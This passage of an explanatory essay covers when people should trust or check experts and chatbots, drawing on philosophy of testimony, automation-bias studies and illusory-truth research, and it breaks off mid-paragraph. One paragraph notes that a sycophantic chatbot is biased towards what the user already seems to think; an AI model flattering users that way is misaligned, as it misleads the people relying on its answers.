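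The view that a listener should replace her own reasons with an authority's word has other difficulties. When two authorities disagree, a listener who may not weigh their claims has no way to choose between them. If she later loses faith in her authority, she has little evidence of her own to fall back on. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that the view also causes problems when the listener and the authority already agree. A patient with sound reasons of her own would have to exchange them for the doctor's word.

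Lackey instead proposes treating experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh along with everything else. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way. In practice, a doctor's word will usually outweigh a patient's hunch, so the two views differ only in unusual cases.

Weighing is also risky, because people can misjudge how good their evidence is. If the patient holds out in the same five disagreements but is right in only one, her score falls to 87, lower than if she had always deferred. Whether she should weigh or defer therefore depends on how well she can tell strong evidence, such as a vaccination record, from weak evidence, such as a vague memory. She can also mention the memory to the doctor and ask what to make of it.

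Lackey thinks part of an expert's job is to answer questions like "What makes you think so?" She imagines a cancer specialist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a trusted colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks the specialist should not simply assert it, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it.

### How can a novice judge an expert?

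In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record. All five also help in judging a single speaker, including a chatbot.

Novices can rarely assess the technical parts of an argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every point and the other does not. Goldman considers this a reasonable sign of greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can speak that way without knowing more.

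A listener can infer even less from a chatbot's fluency than from a person's. A person who knows nothing about vaccines will usually hesitate or run out of things to say, so fluent talk is at least weak evidence of knowledge. A chatbot can write a smooth paragraph whether or not its answer is right. Any step in its argument that the user can judge for herself is still useful. If it says that protection lasts ten years, she can see that someone who had the injection four years ago is not yet due.

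Agreement between people is weaker evidence for a claim when they are not independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing a claim from a hundred of these followers adds no evidence beyond hearing it from the guru. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person would be less likely to agree if the first were wrong.

Suppose one chatbot's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a second chatbot gives the same answer. The table uses invented figures to show how much the agreement should raise the user's confidence.

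| Second chatbot agrees when the first is right | Second chatbot agrees when the first is wrong | Chance the answer is right, given that they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 94% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because developers train different chatbots on overlapping text, so the chatbots may well share some mistakes. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who tended to consult other AI sources were somewhat more accurate.

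Even asking the same chatbot again can help. Kalai and colleagues, for example, got three different birthdays for the same person from one model, which showed that its answers were guesses. But if a model has learned a mistake from its training text, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

Goldman considers credentials another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the field. A chatbot's nearest equivalents are exam results and benchmark scores. These are evidence, even though they are averages over many questions. A medical degree, however, also shows that its holder has treated people under supervision.

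A chatbot may have fewer conflicts of interest than a human expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. The doctor at the travel clinic may profit from the $50 booster, while a chatbot usually gains nothing from it. But the company behind the chatbot wants her to come back, and a sycophantic chatbot is biased towards what she already seems to think. Goldman warns that novices find it hard to detect a bias shared by a whole field, and the same may be true of a bias shared by most chatbots.

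Goldman thinks track record may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in a particular town a century from now, but on the day anyone there can look up and see whether the prediction was right. A driver who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the repaired car starts.

This test works well for a chatbot when the results are easy to see, such as when it writes a recipe or code. It works badly for the tetanus question, because if the woman has a booster she did not need, she will see no sign that it was unnecessary.

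Unnoticed mistakes also make a track record look too good. If a chatbot gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong and a user discovers only two of the mistakes, it will seem right 98% of the time. She can correct for this by checking many answers at random, including ones that sound right. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time still has about a 12% chance of passing 20 random checks, and the chance falls below 5% only after 29. Even then, the result may not hold for other subjects or for the next version of the chatbot.

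A user has to check some of a chatbot's answers before she has good reason to accept others unchecked. She can use published tests in place of her own checks if they cover questions like hers.

### Do people believe first and doubt later?

Goldman's tests take deliberate thought, but people also judge speakers without trying to. Sperber and colleagues argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. This vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still casually watch where they are going, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

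The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. In one experiment, participants read statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star". Each statement was followed by a signal indicating whether it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as one would expect if belief comes first and rejection takes extra effort.

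Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had a reason to care what a Monishna was. Learning that it is not a star tells you almost nothing, so it is hardly worth the effort of remembering, whereas learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false tells you a good deal about Patrick. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements like the one about Patrick in 2005, they did not find automatic belief.

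People may therefore accept a chatbot's passing remarks with little thought but be more alert when an error would matter to them. Either way, automatic belief does not explain the woman with the tetanus question. She remembered an earlier injection and doubted the answer, but she did not act on her doubt.

Checking may also benefit people other than the checker. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are on their guard. A doctor who expects questions has a reason to be careful with every patient. A chatbot has no reputation at stake in a single conversation, but its developer does, and may respond to complaints and published tests. A user who looks up the right answer protects herself, but she puts pressure on the developer only if she reports the mistake.

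### Can you check something you already know?

Philosophers disagree about whether checking a claim means that you do not believe it. If it does, a doctor has some reason to be offended when a patient checks what they said.

Friedman (2019) holds in *Checking Again* that anyone who is genuinely looking into a question has suspended judgement about it. You may know that you turned off the stove, but when you go back to look, you have reopened the question. She thinks checking again is often good practice even for people who know the answer. We would want a surgeon to look at the chart before amputating an arm, even if the surgeon already knew which arm to remove.

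Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that people can still know something while they double-check it. Suppose one student finishes a maths exam early and goes over her answers, while another, who prepared less, has no time to. It would be odd if the first student stopped knowing her answers because she checked them, while the second still knew hers. Woodard says that people double-check to become more certain, to guard against different kinds of error or to make a belief more stable, and that none of these aims requires them to give up the belief.

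If Woodard is right, a patient who says "I believe you, I just want to make sure" is not contradicting herself, and the doctor has no reason to feel accused. On Friedman's view, the patient does briefly stop believing the doctor. But this need not reflect badly on the doctor, because people suspend judgement about their own memories in the same way when they go back to check the stove.

Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that we ought to double-check whenever we get evidence that our own thinking may be faulty. A chatbot user might have such evidence if she knows that she is tired or that a friendly tone tends to win her over.

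Checking can also go on too long. Friedman describes someone who checks a stove by looking at the dial, feeling the burner, phoning a neighbour and then sending a friend round. She argues that once the evidence is good enough, suspending judgement is no longer justified, even if another check would add a little more evidence.

The rule for when to check gives a similar result for practical reasons. In the tetanus example, a check that finds nothing wrong cuts the chance of error from 10% to about 2%. A second check, just as good and independent of the first, would then be worth only about 87 cents to her, much less than the $3 it costs in effort. This assumes that a check never makes correct advice look wrong.

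### Does a chatbot give you its word?

Hinchman says that a doctor who tells a patient something invites the patient's trust. Sperber and colleagues likewise say that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to providing genuine information, and that this commitment is meant to give the listener a reason to accept what she says.

A chatbot probably cannot make such a commitment, because it has nothing to lose if its answer is wrong and nobody can hold it to account afterwards. On this view its answer is evidence, like a thermometer reading, and a person can check it against another source without insulting the chatbot.

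Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot makes recommendations and gives reasons when asked, and the company that built it could take responsibility for what it tells people. But companies commonly warn users that their chatbots make mistakes, which encourages users to check the answers more than to trust them. So even if there is a promise behind a chatbot's answer, checking the answer does not seem to wrong anyone.

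People can feel rude for checking a chatbot's answer even if doing so wrongs nobody. They also have more reason to check, because they have to rely on the answer being right without anyone having personally vouched for it. A doctor, by contrast, gives advice knowing that the patient can complain to the doctor or the clinic if it is bad.

It could be reasonable to defer to a chatbot if it is reliable enough. Zagzebski's main reason for deferring to the authority of another person's belief is that you will be right more often. That reason would apply equally to a machine with a better record than yours, even though a chatbot is not a person and may not have beliefs. Lackey's objection would also apply, because a user who let the machine's answers replace everything she knew would have no way of noticing its mistakes.

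### Would she check if nobody could know?

A patient who reasonably trusts her doctor looks the same as one who is too embarrassed to speak. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the patient would check the vaccination record on her phone if the doctor left the room for two minutes. The stakes and the effort of looking would be the same, but nobody would see her do it. If she would look then but not in front of the doctor, discomfort was stopping her, and if she still would not look, she has some other reason for not checking.

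A patient may have good reasons to believe what her doctor tells her, or she may be tired or won over by a confident manner. It helps to ask how she would explain why she believed the claim. "She's a doctor and she's seen my record" is a good answer, because it would probably not be true of someone who was just guessing. "It sounded very sure" is a poor one, especially about a chatbot.

People may also misjudge what they would do. Sah and colleagues suspected that people who only imagine an awkward conversation underestimate the discomfort, so someone may sincerely say she would have checked in front of the doctor too. Watching what people do when they think they are unobserved would be better evidence than asking them.

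## How much of the failure to check is automation bias?

Automation bias probably explains much of the failure to check, though its exact share is unknown. In flight simulators, people often fail to check automated aids, which cannot take offense, so people can fail to check even when checking carries no social risk. People follow chatbots' wrong answers in much the same way, but most experiments on this cannot separate inattention or misplaced trust from courtesy.

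### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, a tenant might miss a rent increase because a chatbot left it out of a summary of her contract. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, someone might book a needless tetanus injection on a chatbot's advice.

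The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment on both errors in 1999. Skitka describes it most fully in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew a simple simulator alone. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed one button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red.

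Half the students also had an automated aid that displayed alerts about these events and instructions for responding to them. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but that the gauges and map were always right.

Students faced 100 events over about an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of these instructions, and nine followed all six.

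The correct information was on the same screen, so the students could check the aid with little more than a glance. They also did not think it was infallible. On average, they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%.

Still, relying on the aid helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A student who followed the aid's instructions exactly, and did nothing else, would have responded correctly to 88, almost as many as the students with the aid averaged.

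The evidence is stronger for omission errors than for commission errors. Students without an aid faced the same unannounced events, which gives a fair comparison for omission errors. But they had no wrong instructions to follow, so there is no similar comparison for commission errors, and some of the 65% commission error rate may reflect ordinary mistakes in reading the gauges.

### Do professionals check more?

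Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the warning alone did not justify it.

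In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether pilots of modern airliners would be more careful if they expected to answer for their decisions. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

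Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success with students. In an experiment they published in 2000, holding students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. Social pressure can therefore encourage checking, although it can also make a patient keep quiet to avoid offending her doctor. A nurse who has to justify a dose to her manager, for example, has a good reason to look it up.

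### Where attention goes

In an influential 2010 account, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias and complacency as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice when it fails. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling, and as long as the machine works, nothing draws her attention back. She may also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

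This explains why complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to do at the same time. It also helps explain why experts become complacent too, and why practice alone does not prevent it. A pilot may know how to confirm an engine fire but have their attention on another task.

The 1999 experiment fits this account only partly. If the aid had freed the students' attention for other tasks, they should have tracked the target better than students without it. Their tracking was not significantly better, and they did not find the work easier. Many seem to have handed responsibility to the aid. Students who followed more wrong instructions were more likely to agree afterwards that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match).

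Alberdi (2009) warns that even the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because errors that look like over-reliance have several causes. Someone who never thinks of her vaccination record when a chatbot recommends a booster may not have been paying attention. The woman in the tetanus example doubted the answer, so inattention does not explain why she didn't check. She may have thought the chatbot knew better, or found the record too much trouble to look up.

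### A gauge has no face to protect

Checking a gauge can't offend a warning light, and the students in the simulator worked alone, so their checks couldn't offend a human adviser either. They still followed most of the wrong instructions. People can therefore fail to check a machine even when checking carries no social risk.

However, according to the theory of computers as social actors, people may be considerate towards a machine without realising it. The students may have treated the aid as a kind of colleague.

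Skitka's next experiment makes this explanation less likely. In it, 144 students used the same simulator, and some learned in training that they *must* verify every instruction the aid gave. An order to check should remove any rudeness from checking. But students under this order still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, which was not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students who had learned only that they *could* verify them.

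Explaining the two kinds of error to students worked better, reducing the average to 2.59, but it did not reduce omission errors. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second student as co-pilot made a significant difference to either kind of error, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to do.

Skitka's explanations for automation bias are partly social. According to Aviation Today, she says that people take the path of least effort, slack off when they share a task, feel less responsible for a shared result, and tend to obey authority figures, including computers that seem smarter than them. Only obedience might involve social discomfort. A student might obey because she thinks the computer knows better, which is epistemic deference, or because contradicting it feels uncomfortable. The experiments did not measure that discomfort.

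People may still feel awkward about doubting a chatbot, which, unlike a warning light, talks to them.

### When the machine has manners

Some researchers have studied etiquette in automation by varying how considerate the machine is towards its user. Miller complained in 2000 that many "intelligent" interfaces behaved like little children, interrupting people's work to show off what they could do. Etiquette in this research therefore includes good timing as well as polite words.

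In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) studied what they called "largely unpersonified machines". People in a flight simulator diagnosed engine faults with help from an automated adviser. A considerate version waited for a suitable moment to give advice, while a rude one interrupted and hurried them. The researchers also varied how often the advice was right.

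In one experiment, people performed about as well with a polite adviser as with a rude one that was roughly 20 percentage points more reliable, and they trusted the two about equally. Performance improved along with trust, so the experiment showed no sign of the complacency that trust based on good manners could cause.

The result does not show that people felt obliged to be polite in return, because an interruption also distracts the user from the task, which could lower performance even if the user has no sense of manners.

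Later experiments have given mixed results. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (Guyton, Pak and Rovira, 2024) compared good and bad etiquette in aids that were right 60% or 80% of the time. Some aids only summarised a situation, while more advanced ones recommended what to do. Bad etiquette improved performance with the more advanced aids. The researchers suggest that a rude aid may make people less confident in their own abilities, and so more willing to use its help, or may make them more alert.

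Relying more on an aid helps only when the aid is right. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin therefore tested whether a polite chatbot would make people less likely to accept false answers. They gave 196 students 30 difficult multiple-choice questions. Some had no help, some had a simulated chatbot with a neutral tone, and some had a polite version that used phrases such as "with respect". The chatbot answered nine questions wrong, each time giving one of the listed options.

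The published averages appear to be shares of all 30 questions. If so, when the chatbot was wrong, students chose its answer about 83% of the time with the neutral version and about 67% of the time with the polite one. The two groups accepted its right answers about equally often (91% and 89%). Students with either chatbot still averaged 68% or 69% on the quiz, compared with 39% for students without one.

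Students accepted fewer mistakes from the polite chatbot than from the other one. They should have accepted more if its courtesy made it feel rude to reject an answer. Their trust in the two chatbots did not differ significantly. Students with the polite one found the task more mentally demanding, so Pak and colleagues suggested that its wording made them pay more attention.

The wording may also have been strange enough to arouse suspicion. The polite version of one false answer, an encyclopedia entry about the designer of a Californian mansion, ended by saying that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry".

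Formal politeness also differs from the warmth that seemed to make people agree more with an AI system in the experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Mizrak and colleagues. "With respect" is more distant than "Amazing question!", which is meant to sound friendly.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how often people follow a modern chatbot when it is plainly wrong. The experiments used puzzles that have an obvious but incorrect answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A quick sum exposes the mistake, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

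In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven such puzzles in a laboratory. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

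The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments. The chatbot figures include puzzles on which people could consult it but chose not to.

| | No chatbot available | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

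The wrong answers misled people who could have solved the puzzles alone. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered the share of correct answers by about 14 percentage points. People opened the chatbot on only about 53% of these puzzles, and it could mislead only those who opened it, so the drop among them was probably about 27 points.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% without it), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

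Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool strategically while still thinking for oneself. But they inferred surrender from the final answer, so they could not distinguish someone who considered the explanation carefully and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The experiments do not show how often people tried to check.

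In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people without a limit (72.3% versus 74.6%).

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation would help. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% among other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

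Because Shaw and Nave always combined the rewards with feedback, we cannot tell which of them caused the improvement. In the rule for when to check, a reward raises the loss from a wrong answer (L), while feedback helps people estimate how likely the chatbot is to be wrong (p). Feedback may also have taught people to recognise this type of puzzle. Even with rewards and feedback, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when no chatbot was available.

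Courtesy probably doesn't explain most of this, because people typed their final answers into a separate box and could reject the chatbot's answer without telling it. But the experiments did not vary whether the chatbot could see the final answer, and they had no human adviser for comparison. The gap between the 80% of wrong answers that people followed here and the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in the simulator doesn't measure the effect of courtesy either, because the tasks were different and people consulted the chatbot by choice, perhaps when they were already stuck.

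### How could researchers tell the causes apart?

An experiment could vary whether the speaker can see the listener checking, who the speaker is, and how much effort checking takes. Researchers have run useful parts of this experiment separately.

| What the researchers varied | Experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the adviser could see the decision | Sah and colleagues | People decided whether to follow a human adviser, not whether to check a fact |
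| Whether people disagreed with a human or a robot | Lumer and colleagues | It measured how people phrased disagreement, not how often they checked |
| How much effort it took to check an AI system's explanation | Vasconcelos and colleagues | It did not vary social discomfort |

Varying effort alone would not show whether embarrassment also keeps people from checking, because making checks easier can increase checking even when embarrassment is part of the reason people avoid it. In the tetanus example, cutting the effort of finding the vaccination record from $3 to $1 would make the patient look, even though her embarrassment had not changed.

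Varying only the speaker would not be enough either. If people checked a chatbot more often than a doctor, that could be because they feel freer to doubt it or because they think it is less reliable.

Researchers could test whether people's checking depends on the source finding out about it. They could give every participant the same written answer to a health question, telling one group that it came from a doctor, another that it came from a chatbot and a third that it came from an ordinary web page. Half of each group would also learn that the source will receive a notice if they look the answer up. The notice should not change how reliable the answer seems or how hard it is to check, so it mainly changes how socially awkward it feels to check.

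The web page serves as a control because people may behave differently when they feel watched, whoever is watching. They might even check more, as the students did when Skitka and colleagues held them accountable. Researchers could subtract the notice's effect with the web page from its effect with the doctor and with the chatbot.

In an invented example, 45% of people check an answer when there is no notice, whatever its source. With a notice, 30% check the doctor's answer, 40% the chatbot's and 45% the web page's. Social discomfort would then stop 15 people in 100 from checking the doctor's answer and 5 in 100 from checking the chatbot's. Most of the 60 people in 100 who did not check the chatbot's answer would have had another reason. Repeating the test with an easy check and a slow one would show how much of the remaining failure to check was due to effort.

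To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point drop at the usual level of significance, such an experiment would need about 160 people with a notice and 160 without. To detect the 5-point drop for the chatbot, it would need about 1,500 in each group. A small study could easily find that people are embarrassed to check a doctor and miss a weaker embarrassment about checking a chatbot.

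## Why does a fluent answer feel true, and do people remember where it came from?

A fluent answer can feel true because people mistake being easy to understand for being right. They may also remember the answer but forget where it came from, and then credit it to a better source. Either habit can weaken their doubts before they check the answer. However, ease of reading does not seem to be the main reason people find a false claim more believable in a chat window than on an ordinary page.

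### Ease as a sign of truth

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that ease can be a fair clue to truth, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But ease can also come from things unrelated to truth. In *Why we believe chatbots* (2026), Jaidka and Cai mention experiments in which people found statements more truthful in a clear font, and sayings more accurate when they rhymed.

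Repetition also makes a claim easier to take in. The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer after meeting it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the first demonstration, in 1977. Hasher and colleagues had college students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Students rated repeated statements, both true and false, as more valid than those that appeared only once.

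Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated that repeating a statement raised its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would score higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for standard statements such as trivia (0.41).

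The effect also appears when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. A chatbot that makes a claim, explains it and restates it in a summary might therefore make the claim more believable, although these studies did not test chatbots. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The more often people had seen a statement, the truer it seemed to them.

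Trusting a familiar claim is often sensible. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people seek out trustworthy company and reliable news, so the claims they meet repeatedly may well be true more often than unfamiliar ones. Ease of reading is a much poorer guide to whether a chatbot's answer is true, because a chatbot's mistakes can read as smoothly as its correct answers.

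### Does knowing better help?

Knowledge does not always protect people from the effect. Fazio and colleagues tested this in 2015. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes one of their experiments, in which 39 people judged whether 176 statements were true. Half were statements most people could judge from general knowledge, such as "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and half were obscure. Participants had seen half of the statements earlier in the experiment.

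The researchers compared two accounts of how people judge a statement, which Schmidt and Heck (2026) set out in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, they may rely on ease first, and consult their knowledge only if they don't. The chance that someone accepts a false statement is then:

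Knowledge first: (1 − K) × F + (1 − K) × (1 − F) × G

Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

K is the chance that a person finds the relevant knowledge when they search for it, F is the chance that they rely on ease and answer "true", and G is the chance that they guess "true" when neither knowledge nor ease helps.

Suppose people have an 80% chance of knowing that a false statement is false, and they guess "true" half the time when they have nothing else to go on. If they never rely on how easy a statement is to process, they accept 10% of false statements. Now suppose repetition creates a 20% chance that people accept a statement because it feels easy, whenever they consult that feeling. They accept 12% of false statements if they consult their knowledge first and the feeling only when they lack knowledge, but 28% if they consult the feeling first.

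Fazio and colleagues' results fitted the account in which ease comes first. Schmidt and Heck's three new experiments also suggested that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones, as that account predicts. But the experiments could not rule out the other account if people know different amounts about true and false statements. Schmidt and Heck also warn that F, which is meant to measure ease, may measure familiarity or recognition instead, and that other ways of making statements easier to read, such as changing the contrast, have had mixed results. The effect of repetition is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

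If the woman with the tetanus question reads the chatbot's claim again next month, she may accept it without thinking of her earlier injection.

### The same words in a different format

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 1,222 people in total, on whether a chat format makes people more credulous. Participants saw the same short answers on general topics as an encyclopedia page or as a video of a chatbot typing, or watched a voice assistant speak them.

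Some answers contained deliberate errors. One correctly advised people to make loud noises if they met a wolf, but said this would stop the wolf from noticing them.

Participants rated accurate answers as more credible than faulty ones. In both experiments, this gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia. For the text chatbot, it was significantly smaller than for the encyclopedia only in the second experiment (p = .029; p = .212 in the first). The evidence that typed chat makes errors harder to notice is therefore weaker than the evidence that speech does.

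Participants also rated how easy the information was to take in and how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Encyclopedia | Typing chatbot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease, first experiment | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
| Ease, second experiment | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Intelligent being, first experiment | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
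| Intelligent being, second experiment | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |

People found the voice assistant more credible than the encyclopedia even though speech was harder to take in, so ease cannot explain the difference. The two written formats also did not differ significantly in ease. The sense of an intelligent being is a better candidate, and people who felt it more strongly also tended to find the answers more credible. But the researchers did not vary that feeling separately, so they could not show that it made the answers more credible.

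Anderl and colleagues suggest that a conversational format leads people to apply the rules of human conversation, including the expectation that speakers try to be truthful. This expectation would make people think a claim is less likely to be wrong, rather than make them feel ruder for doubting it.

The format had no clear effect on checking. In the first experiment, 44 of 600 people admitted looking something up online, and the share did not differ significantly between formats. With so few people checking, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants also only watched someone else's exchange. The first experiment took place in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and people may react differently to a chat window now that they are used to one.

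A newer experiment found a clearer difference between written formats. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026), Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero showed 405 people in Poland four health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

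On a scale from 1 to 5, the false texts scored 2.17 for credibility when presented as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The true texts scored about the same in every format (3.09 to 3.20). Frequent chatbot users were no better than other people at resisting the false texts in the chatbot format.

The false texts were most believable on the forum, so faith in machines cannot be the whole explanation. A conversational style may have made people less critical, but the formats also differed in other ways, such as the photograph in the article and the forum username, which suggested that the writer was a health expert. People leaned towards disbelief even in the chatbot format, where the average rating for false texts was below the midpoint.

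Conversation can also make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people deciding whether to eat at a restaurant were more likely to mention that they hadn't been given its grade when a conversation had left it out than when a Yelp listing had.

Readers may struggle to tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the format. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They rated correct answers only 0.16 standard deviations higher than incorrect ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correct answer would be rated above an incorrect one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

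### How people work out where a memory came from

The standard account of source monitoring is *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia article of the same name that a memory typically doesn't include a record of its source, so people infer the source from whatever they can recall, such as sights, sounds, places, feelings and thoughts.

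People compare these details with what they would expect from each possible source. A memory of a real event, for example, usually contains more visual detail than a memory of an imagined one. They also consider whether the memory is plausible. Someone may clearly remember Frank talking at a party, then realise that Frank was out of town that week.

People usually decide quickly where they learned something, but they take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors if they were distracted when they learned it, or if the possible sources resemble each other.

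Suppose the woman asks a chatbot how often adults need a tetanus booster, and it wrongly says every five years. She thinks it is ten, but she is cooking and doesn't look it up. Later that evening she visits her health service's website to find the clinic's opening hours.

Three weeks later her brother asks whether he is due for a booster. She remembers reading "every five years" in a plain sentence on her phone one evening in the kitchen. These details fit the health service's website as well as the chatbot, and the sentence sounds like something a health service would publish, so she tells him she read it on the website.

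Her guess that the statement came from the health service is wrong but reasonable. Suppose she expects 80% of the health service's statements to sound that sober and precise, and 40% of the chatbot's. If she otherwise thinks the two sources equally likely, the chance that it came from the health service is 80/(80 + 40), or about 67%.

The mistake also makes her less likely to check. If she now puts the chance of error at 2% instead of 10%, the expected benefit of checking in the worked example falls from $4 to 80 cents, below the $3 of effort it takes. Her brother does not know that the advice came from a chatbot.

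Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, studied a similar kind of forgetting. They showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands, half labelled "Advertisement" and half labelled with the name of an independent testing institute. After memorising digits for about ten minutes, the students rated the statements again, without labels, and said where each one had come from.

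The labels mattered much less the second time. On a scale from −3 to +3, believable statements first scored 1.37 with the institute's name and 0.66 when labeled as advertisements. The second time, they scored 0.91 and 0.64. The students had largely forgotten the labels and guessed the source from how believable each statement sounded, so they were more likely to attribute the doubtful ones to advertising.

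In this case, forgetting mostly reduced the credit people gave the trustworthy source and barely increased the credit they gave the advertisements. People can also guess cautiously. In an experiment in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, people who had forgotten a statement's source tended to assume that it was an advertisement. Someone who distrusts chatbots may similarly blame one for a claim she read elsewhere. These experiments make the mistake about the health service plausible, but they don't show how often people make it.

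### Whose idea was it?

People can also mistake a chatbot's contribution for their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person gave 40 ideas of a few words and then wrote a sentence about each one, but had to take half of the ideas and half of the sentences from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

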